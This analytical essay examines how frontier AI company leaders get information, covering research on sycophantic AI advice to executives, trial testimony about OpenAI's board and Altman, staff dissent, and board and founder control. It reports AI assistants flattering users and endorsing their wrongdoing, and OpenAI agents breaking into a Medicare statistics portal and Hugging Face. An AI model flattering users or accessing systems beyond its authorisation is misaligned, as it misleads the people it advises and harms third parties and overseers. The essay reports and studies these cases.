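The evidence is most direct for financial stakes, because court exhibits and company filings show what leaders own and which decisions could benefit them. There is also direct evidence that leaders give money to close colleagues and ask investors for favours, but any effect on the advice they receive is inferred. The idea that wealth distorts leaders' judgement by insulating them from ordinary life remains conjecture.

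## AI assistants as advisers to executives

An AI assistant may tell a leader what they want to hear, even though it has no shares or career to protect. Developers train assistants partly to satisfy users, and people tend to like agreement, so training can make assistants sycophantic even if no one intends it.

### How much executives say they trust AI

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs. The 503 executives in the survey included vice presidents and owners as well as chief executives. Of these executives, 32.8 per cent said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of workers who were not managers (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, Axios).

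The survey question may not have been about important decisions. Peck writes only of trusting AI over one's own judgement. The phrase "critical decisions" comes from *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* (2026), a retelling of the Axios story in the Turkish newspaper Sabah. An executive who trusts AI to check a spreadsheet might have agreed without wanting it to choose an acquisition. Peck also points out that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice when the stakes are high.

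Managers below executive level trusted AI about as much as executives did (34.8 per cent), so great power is unlikely to explain the result. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that executives need quick answers to many questions, and that AI is good at summaries but less good at the specific problems other workers face. An executive who asks for a market overview may therefore get better results from AI than an engineer trying to fix a fault.

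The result seems to conflict with See and colleagues' finding that feeling powerful makes people take less advice. But their participants thought they were hearing from another person, and a leader may find it easier to defer to a machine than to a possible rival. Executives may also trust AI in principle and still ignore it when it disagrees with them. Researchers could check this by measuring how much weight executives give to advice from AI.

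Other surveys report even more trust, but software companies paid for them. Confluent, which sells tools for handling real-time data, found that 62 per cent of British business leaders used AI for most of their decisions, and 70 per cent doubted their own judgement when AI disagreed. According to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 91 per cent also said that real-time data would make them more confident in AI, a result that could help Confluent sell its tools.

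Answers also depend on what the AI does. In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS, about three-quarters trusted generative AI but only 66 per cent trusted AI agents, which act with less supervision (Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026)). None of these surveys can show whether the trust is justified, because that depends on how good the advice is.

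### When the assistant takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The study used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts.

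On average, the models endorsed the user's action 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of those posts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers had set the model to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's behaviour.

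Participants who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

Participants rated the agreeable replies as better and were more willing to use the model again after receiving them. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted replies labelled as AI less, but the label did not change how much the replies affected their judgement. A leader who knows that an assistant is software may therefore still be influenced by its flattery.

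### When advice weakens a first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The set included dividing money between savings and shares, forecasting a company's earnings, and deciding how much to give a stranger.

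Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. One behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already leaned, this gap should grow.

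| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, but it reduced the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic one left the gap almost unchanged. Yet 82 per cent of the 249 specialist researchers surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it.

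Participants also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer, which matters because moving away from a first leaning is not always an improvement. Their errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised points people had overlooked, and that these outweighed its bias.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence more than the ordinary one did, but seemed to improve their accuracy less. This could make a leader overconfident. A founder who tells an assistant to be encouraging may be giving it much the same instruction that the researchers gave the more sycophantic chatbot.

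### Why both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI model with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an AI chat with no chat. An assistant can be worse than a critical adviser but still better than no adviser.

In the experiment on real conflicts, people who talked to the disapproving model rated how right they were at about 4.2 out of 7 on average, and those who talked to the agreeable model at about 5.2. Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that had no conversation, so the results don't show how much of this difference the agreeable model caused. If people in such a group would have averaged 4.2, the agreeable model caused the whole difference, but if they would have averaged 5.5, even that model made participants slightly less sure of themselves.

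In both studies, more sycophancy made people hold more firmly to their original position. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, useful information offset this effect. An assistant may have less to add in a personal quarrel, because it has only the user's account and the user's self-image is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and other tasks, but dividing a few dollars with a stranger is much less personal than a quarrel with a friend. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm in decisions that involve someone's identity or ego.

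The studies also seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a model that endorsed their behaviour to one that condemned it, but Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may simply want some agreement, but not too much.

A chief executive faces both kinds of decision. Setting a research budget resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, and an assistant might well point out something the leader missed. Deciding how to treat a safety researcher who has criticised the leader in public is closer to the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. A leader should be warier of a reassuring answer about the second kind of decision.

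### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Neither of those studies tested executives. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) ran an experiment with about 300 managers and executives, reported in the Harvard Business Review article *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. Participants looked at recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast the price a month later. According to Dataconomy, the researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone could revise their forecast.

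Participants who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made people overconfident.

Flattery may have played little part, because ChatGPT could have been too optimistic about Nvidia's shares whatever the user thought. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models overestimate how much recent price trends will continue. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. Nvidia's share price had risen a great deal, so a model that overestimates trends would tend to predict further gains.

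The experiment's main weakness is that everyone forecast the same price, so there was only one outcome to compare the forecasts with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average first forecast was $140, that ChatGPT users raised theirs to $150, and that the discussion groups lowered theirs to $136. The discussion groups would be more accurate if the price ended the month at $135, but the ChatGPT users would be more accurate if it ended at $155. To find out whose judgement is better, researchers would need forecasts for many companies over many months.

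The ChatGPT version is also out of date. The article appeared on 1 July 2025, after the researchers had checked the month-long forecasts, so the executives must have used ChatGPT by about the start of June, before the release of GPT-5. Conlon and Schwardmann's study is a better guide to recent models, although its participants were members of the public.

Newer models may give better information without being less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024.

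### What is different for a chief executive

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave the chatbot a fair description of the problem, because the researchers had written one for them. A chief executive's question usually depends on private facts that the assistant cannot check. If subordinates have left the worst test results out of a summary, the assistant and the leader will both be missing them.

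AI can also remove important caveats from a report before it reaches the leader. An analyst might write that a model passed its safety tests provided customers cannot remove a filter. An AI summary might say that it passed with the filter on, and a manager's briefing might say only that it passed. Each version is true, but the chief executive never learns that the result depends on customers being unable to remove the filter. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss of caveats "qualification attrition". Hill proposes it as a theory and has not tested it.

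An assistant could also help a leader get around these filters. If it had access to the original test records, it could find the missing condition in seconds, whereas a busy chief executive would probably never read those records. None of these experiments tested whether leaders would ask for such checks, or whether an assistant would perform the checks reliably.

Repeated use is the only one of these differences that researchers have tested directly, though not on executives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People using the sycophantic AI became more inclined than the neutral group to ask AI for advice relative to friends and family, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, mainly because they felt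 understood rather than because they became more certain. The effect was small, but a chief executive might use an assistant every day for years.

Regular use may also teach people to discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others did. But these people had chosen to use AI often, so they may have differed in other ways.

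Staff may shift their estimates toward the assistant's answer if they believe it will decide the matter. They can often put the leader's question to the same assistant to guess what the leader will think. Suppose the subordinate in the yes-men example, whose research points to 12 months, reports 9 to stay close to the assistant's answer of 6. A leader who averages the two answers then gets 7.5 months, rather than the 9 that an estimate of 12 would have given. The leader thinks the two opinions are independent but has counted part of the assistant's answer twice. A leader can reduce this problem by collecting estimates from staff before anyone consults the assistant.

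No experiment has tested this effect on staff. In Confluent's survey, 46 per cent of leaders said they relied more on AI than on colleagues' advice, and 65 per cent thought decision-making had become less collaborative, according to Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026). These answers are consistent with staff advice losing influence, but they come only from leaders. Confluent did not ask subordinates whether they had started to hold back.

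The head of an AI company may take advice from a product the company sells. Employees who question the advice are also criticising the product, perhaps in front of the person who most wants it to succeed. The leader also has a reason to believe the product gives sound and impartial answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies had more effect on people who thought the source was objective.

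However, these leaders can learn about an assistant's faults from the people who built it. Technical knowledge seems to make people more cautious. In a survey by the software company TeamViewer, 70 per cent of executives trusted AI to forecast business scenarios, compared with about half of IT decision-makers (ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*). Nobody has tested whether selling an assistant makes a leader more or less likely to follow its advice. Using a competitor's assistant would remove the commercial interest but not the sycophancy, so a leader should also ask for advice without revealing which answer they prefer.

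## Testimony and reporting from frontier AI companies

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, volunteers and the heads of companies outside frontier AI. In April and May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman's former colleagues testified about what he had told them and what they had told the board about him. Much of their testimony concerned November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him five days later.

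OpenAI's board oversaw the company to serve its nonprofit mission and depended on Altman for much of what it knew. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how well he informed the board than of how well his staff informed him.

### What the directors knew first-hand

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had been a director since 2021, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both women knew firsthand what the company had told them, so their testimony on this point is strong.

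Board members could only infer why Altman had not told them about the release of ChatGPT. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, writes that Toner came to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board with oversight. But he may have thought the release too minor to mention, since few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

Toner also testified that Altman did not give the board complete information about safety risks (Local News Matters, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a committee called the Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. After GPT-4 came out, Toner learned that Microsoft had released a version without the committee's approval.

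*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board the committee had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. If this is accurate, it is more damaging than the ChatGPT episode, because it was a false statement and not just an omission. But Hagey relied on insiders who were not under oath.

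The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023, is harder to resolve. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had agreed that a new model could skip the committee's review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Reports of what Altman told the directors differ. Local News Matters reported that he said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review, while a Bloomberg story republished by Mint reported that he said a new model had passed its safety review when it had not. The first statement could be an honest mistake about the rules, but the second would be a false claim about a past event.

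### How the case against Altman reached the board

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another director, had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His chance came after several directors left in quick succession. This fits Fracassi and Tate's finding that directors with ties to a chief executive provide weaker oversight.

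Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a self-deleting email with a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he spent months gathering the evidence, while Reuters reports in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) that he spent about a year.

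Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never checked with Lightcap, or with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion on the GPT-4 Turbo review Altman had allegedly misreported. In his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but nothing that changed his view.

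The directors therefore risked the kind of double counting that DeMarzo and colleagues modelled. Toner said that both Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had strengthened the board's own. If one credible complaint triples the odds that an accusation is true, two independent complaints would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent, but one complaint heard twice should raise it only to 75 per cent.

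This problem affects only part of the case. Screenshots can be checked against the original messages, and the directors also had their own experiences. McCauley testified that many small interactions had made her doubt whether she could trust what Altman said. Toner said there was no single cause, only a pattern of behaviour. In a 2024 interview quoted by Fortune (2024), she said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. A board that judges incidents one at a time may take years to notice such a pattern.

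The pattern was more about honesty than any particular danger. Fortune (2023) reports that Toner told the Wall Street Journal soon afterwards that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. Murati also said her complaints were about management. Their testimony is good evidence that the board had lost confidence in its main source of information, but it does not show that Altman hid a specific catastrophic risk.

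The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether they had interviewed them. Asking more people would have made a leak to Altman more likely, but Sutskever said it simply had not occurred to him to check with those people himself. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Murati and the staff letter

The directors also misjudged how employees would react. Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly either way, but more than 750 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati, whose complaints had contributed to the dismissal, was the first to sign.

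*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the board made Murati interim chief executive after removing Altman, but she pressed the directors to justify their decision and was soon texting Altman about how he might return. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have given the decision legitimacy by telling the staff that her own concerns had contributed to it.

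Murati's two positions may be consistent. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and was worried about the company falling apart. Someone can think a chief executive manages badly and still expect his sudden removal to do more harm. Sutskever changed sides for a similar reason, signing the letter to try to save the company.

Even so, many employees signed without knowing what Murati had told the directors. The 750 signatures were therefore good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but weak evidence that the board was wrong about him. Later signers could also see that hundreds of colleagues had already signed, which made signing safer and refusing more conspicuous.

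Toner and two other directors left when Altman returned. In text messages shown at the trial, Altman discussed who should join the new board with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other Microsoft executives. According to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Mint, Microsoft's technology chief rejected one candidate with a "strong, strong no". Altman, whom the old board had found hard to oversee, was thus helping to choose the new board.

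### Altman's answers

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman denied being dishonest and disagreed with the testimony against him. When Musk's lawyer raised particular accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the testimony or said he was not aware of it. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

According to the Croatian news site tportal, Altman wrote in a blog post before the trial that he was not proud of his tendency to avoid conflict, which had harmed OpenAI. This tendency could explain some of the complaints without any plan to deceive. Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and Sutskever said Altman gave him and a colleague conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. Avoiding conflict is a less convincing explanation for inventing a legal opinion,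 if Altman did that.

Whatever his motive, a chief executive who adjusts what he says to match each listener's views gives his executives little reason to repeat an objection. He may then miss information that an argument would have brought out and end up poorly informed, much like a leader surrounded by yes men.

### What the witnesses had at stake

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging passages, and several witnesses had interests of their own.

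Zilis has four children with Musk and works for his brain-implant company, Neuralink. After Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay friendly with the other founders "to keep information flowing", and he said yes. By the time she became a director, she had already been one of his sources of information about OpenAI, which he would later compete with. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she was a director.

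Sutskever and Murati both run AI companies that could benefit if OpenAI lost customers or staff. But Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal if Musk won, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He criticized Altman despite these interests, which makes his criticism more credible. Murati's criticism is more credible because she put some of it in writing in September 2022, long before she had a rival company or there was a lawsuit, in a document apparently shared with Altman.

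Toner had her own conflict with Altman. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. But Sutskever also thought the paper was close to inappropriate, and at one point he supported her removal. He recalled that she was the director most in favour of merging with Anthropic, an option the board discussed briefly after dismissing Altman. None of this makes her account of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter less believable, especially as Zilis, whose loyalties were very different, described the board's reaction similarly.

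### What the verdict settled

*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge then dismissed the case. Only two claims remained by then, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The judge had said during the trial that the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed, but they could find that Musk had missed the deadline without believing either side about Altman. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes the testimony about what the board knew.

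### Disagreeing with Musk

According to evidence at the trial, Musk also called an intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" after Achiam challenged him over AI safety at a company meeting in OpenAI's early years. Dario Amodei, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, helped give Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a donkey's backside. The judge let the jury see a photograph of the trophy.

Being insulted in front of colleagues is a real harm, and everyone else at the meeting learned that disagreement could lead to it. But Achiam's career did not suffer, and he is now OpenAI's chief futurist. It probably helped that his colleagues supported him and that Musk left in 2018 without the control of the company he had wanted. An employee who challenges a founder with lasting control cannot count on colleagues' support or on the founder leaving.

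Zilis testified that OpenAI's founders wanted to be sure of reaching Musk when he was "in a good head space", and she and Altman worked out by text message how to handle his moods. People who work around a leader's moods may eventually tell the leader everything, but they will tend to deliver bad news late. Zilis's evidence is persuasive because she is close to Musk. Altman's claim that Musk demotivated researchers by ranking their achievements deserves more caution, since Musk was trying to have him removed.

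### Researchers who can influence their bosses

Subordinates in the yes-men model depend on the leader for pay and promotion, but some AI researchers can easily find another job. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the best of them has raised their pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

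OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised.

Brockman's decision is the clearest example, but he may have had other reasons for it. A company spokesperson attributed OpenAI's policy positions to the rapid progress of its own technology. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. These pressures all grew in the same months, so their effects are hard to separate. Anyone who wants credit for the change also has a reason to exaggerate the researchers' role.

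Researchers can change a company's policy by changing its leader's incentives, without changing what the leader believes. A chief executive who thinks the staff are wrong about a risk may still give way to stop them leaving, but the policy may not last if the job market weakens. Only a small group has this influence. Employees whom the company can easily replace are still in the position that Prendergast described.

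Many employees have nonetheless spoken publicly. More than 1,000 people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed open letters such as the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Curi. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Coxon gave up his job and his colleagues risked theirs, which shows that they were sincere. Leaders therefore had more reason to take their concerns seriously than if they had complained anonymously, although the concerns could still be wrong.

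On 1 October OpenAI gave its staff a reason to be careful when it dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The BBC understands that OpenAI did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, according to its report *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, published by KBC.

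OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot check its stated reason for the dismissals. That reason may well be true, since a company has to protect secrets whatever its employees think about safety. But employees who are unsure why their colleagues lost their jobs may still keep quiet, as Morrison and Milliken's theory of silence predicts. They may be especially reluctant to talk to outside evaluators, who are one of the few sources of information about a company's models that its managers do not control.

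Another critic, David Robinson, had left the week before. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had become dangerous. He was close enough to the safety work to have an informed opinion, but his charge is something like overconfidence, and testing it would require comparing the company's past forecasts with their outcomes.

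### How slowly news of the Medicare breach travelled

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time, and the last is nine days after OpenAI's email.

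| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The prime minister's office and cybersecurity officials have heard | 19 September | 9 |

News of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for more than half of that time. Its staff found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review followed the revelation that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before the review,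 even an honest subordinate could not have warned Altman about the Medicare breach, because nobody had looked for it.

The next four weeks are harder to excuse. Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on the Guardian, adds that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter. If so, the staff who classified it may not have seen an urgent need to tell senior managers or a foreign government. Kwon said the company had learned to give a warning even with partial information.

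The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice. They then had to confirm that the vulnerability was real before telling their superiors. News can therefore take days to reach an organisation's leaders even when nobody has a reason to hide it.

The case is good evidence of how quickly OpenAI informed outsiders, but none of these dates shows when Altman, the chief executive, found out. The August date concerns the security team, and the published emails concern the government. Altman declined to appear before the inquiry, so its members could not ask him.

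The Hugging Face case moved faster because the victim had noticed the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. No one outside OpenAI had raised the alarm about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

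By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. A leader who wants to know what the company's agents have done may therefore have to fund an expensive search, as well as encourage staff to speak up.

In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. Managers told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had not taken customers' data and they believed he was acting alone, according to Mezha.Media's *Хакер викрав секрети OpenAI, але компанія вирішила не розповідати про інцидент публічно* (2024). The board did hear bad news from management in this case, an exception to the pattern Toner described.

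### Competition as another explanation

Altman and other leaders may have understood the risks well and gone ahead because they expected rivals to do the same. If so, better information would have changed little. Poor information cannot fully explain the release of ChatGPT, because Altman, unlike the directors, knew about the launch.

Murati's document from September 2022 suggests that a leader can press for results while admitting that he is poorly informed. She wrote that OpenAI's main goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how the company got there. She also complained that he often told her OpenAI was moving too slowly, but that he might be wrong because he did not know what was going on. Murati asked him to come to her directly and hold detailed reviews until he understood the situation.

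In late November 2026, Altman expressed concern about the pace of AI, and OpenAI complained that it did not know its rivals' standards. Both statements fit the idea of well-informed leaders under pressure. But such statements are easy to make, and a leader who wanted to move fast for other reasons, such as ambition or money, would also find it convenient to blame competitors.

An example makes the complaint about other companies' standards more precise. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both delay a risky model and 4 if both release it early, while a company that delays alone gains nothing. If releasing alone is worth 12, each leader does better by releasing whatever the other does, and only a rule that binds both companies will stop them. If releasing alone is worth 8, each leader would rather delay as long as the other does. A leader should then delay if the chance that the rival will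 also delay is at least two-thirds.

OpenAI's complaint makes sense in the second case, where information about rivals could change the decision. Its support for the California audit bill and Kwon's statement that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of AI security incidents are both consistent with that case. In the first case, knowing more about rivals would not help, and leaders who asked for it would only be explaining a choice they had already made.

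Anthropic delayed training its next model and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any guarantee that their rivals would slow down, which suggests that competitive pressure has limits. However, both companies may also have had commercial reasons for caution, and a delay of a few weeks is much less damaging than falling a year behind.

OpenAI waited four weeks before contacting Australia. The company may have wanted to avoid more bad publicity after the Hugging Face attack, or staff may have misjudged the importance of the breach. Emails between the security team and senior managers could show which is true. Competition is a poor explanation for the wait, because sending an email would not have slowed OpenAI's research.

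Competition may also affect who becomes a leader. Sutskever said in his deposition that the person in charge of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches all human abilities, would most likely be very good at handling power. A company that rewards speed and fundraising may promote someone who would take the same risks even without rivals. Removing the competitive pressure would then change that leader's decisions less than the public statements imply.

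Investigators could compare the risk estimates that the safety staff and the chief executive each wrote down before a particular release. If the estimates were similar and the chief executive released the model anyway, the reason was probably competition or the chief executive's own aims.

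## Boards, staff channels and outside checks at frontier AI companies

Comparing old risk estimates can explain why a chief executive released a dangerous model, but only after the release. To prevent the release, someone other than the chief executive has to learn about the danger in time and have the power to act. Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* who "actually gets to say no" when a company's commercial interests conflict with safety.

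Whether a board, trust, committee or evaluator can check a chief executive depends on whether it has information the chief executive does not filter, whether it can stop a decision, and who can remove it. A committee that can halt a release will not do so if it never sees the worst test results. If the contract gives the company the final decision, an evaluator who sees those results can do no more than complain. A director whom the chief executive can replace has much the same reason to agree as the subordinates in Prendergast's yes-men model.

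*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test. A company that claims someone can stop a model should name that person, give the date the power took effect, and publish a figure outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should also show that someone has used or tested the power under independent observation, or admit that nobody has.

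### Founders' votes

Control rights are the legal powers to appoint, remove or overrule a company's management. In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Dual-class shares can let a founder outvote everyone else.

At Meta, Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and every other share has one vote, the founder has 10*x*/(1 + 9*x*) of the votes. The founder needs only one share in eleven, or about 9 per cent, for half the votes, and has 60 per cent of the votes with 13 per cent of the shares. Meta's directors can legally overrule or dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can replace them at the next election.

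Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Neither runs Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads, and Alphabet's chief executive can overrule Hassabis in the ordinary course of business. The June 2026 share offering at SpaceX, xAI's parent company, concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

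According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Judging by Amodei's holding and the number of shares outstanding, the seven own only about an eighth of Anthropic.

The Class F share also protects the founders' voting power from dilution. At a company with ten-vote shares, a founder whose stake fell from 13 to 8 per cent when the company issued new shares would drop from 60 to about 47 per cent of the votes. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1 per cent however many shares the company sold. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, so Amodei needs three of his co-founders to agree with him.

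### OpenAI's foundation

No founder has a voting majority at OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. In 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 (WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), but by September it had ruled out listing that year (The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026)). Investors therefore cannot read about its controls in a public prospectus.

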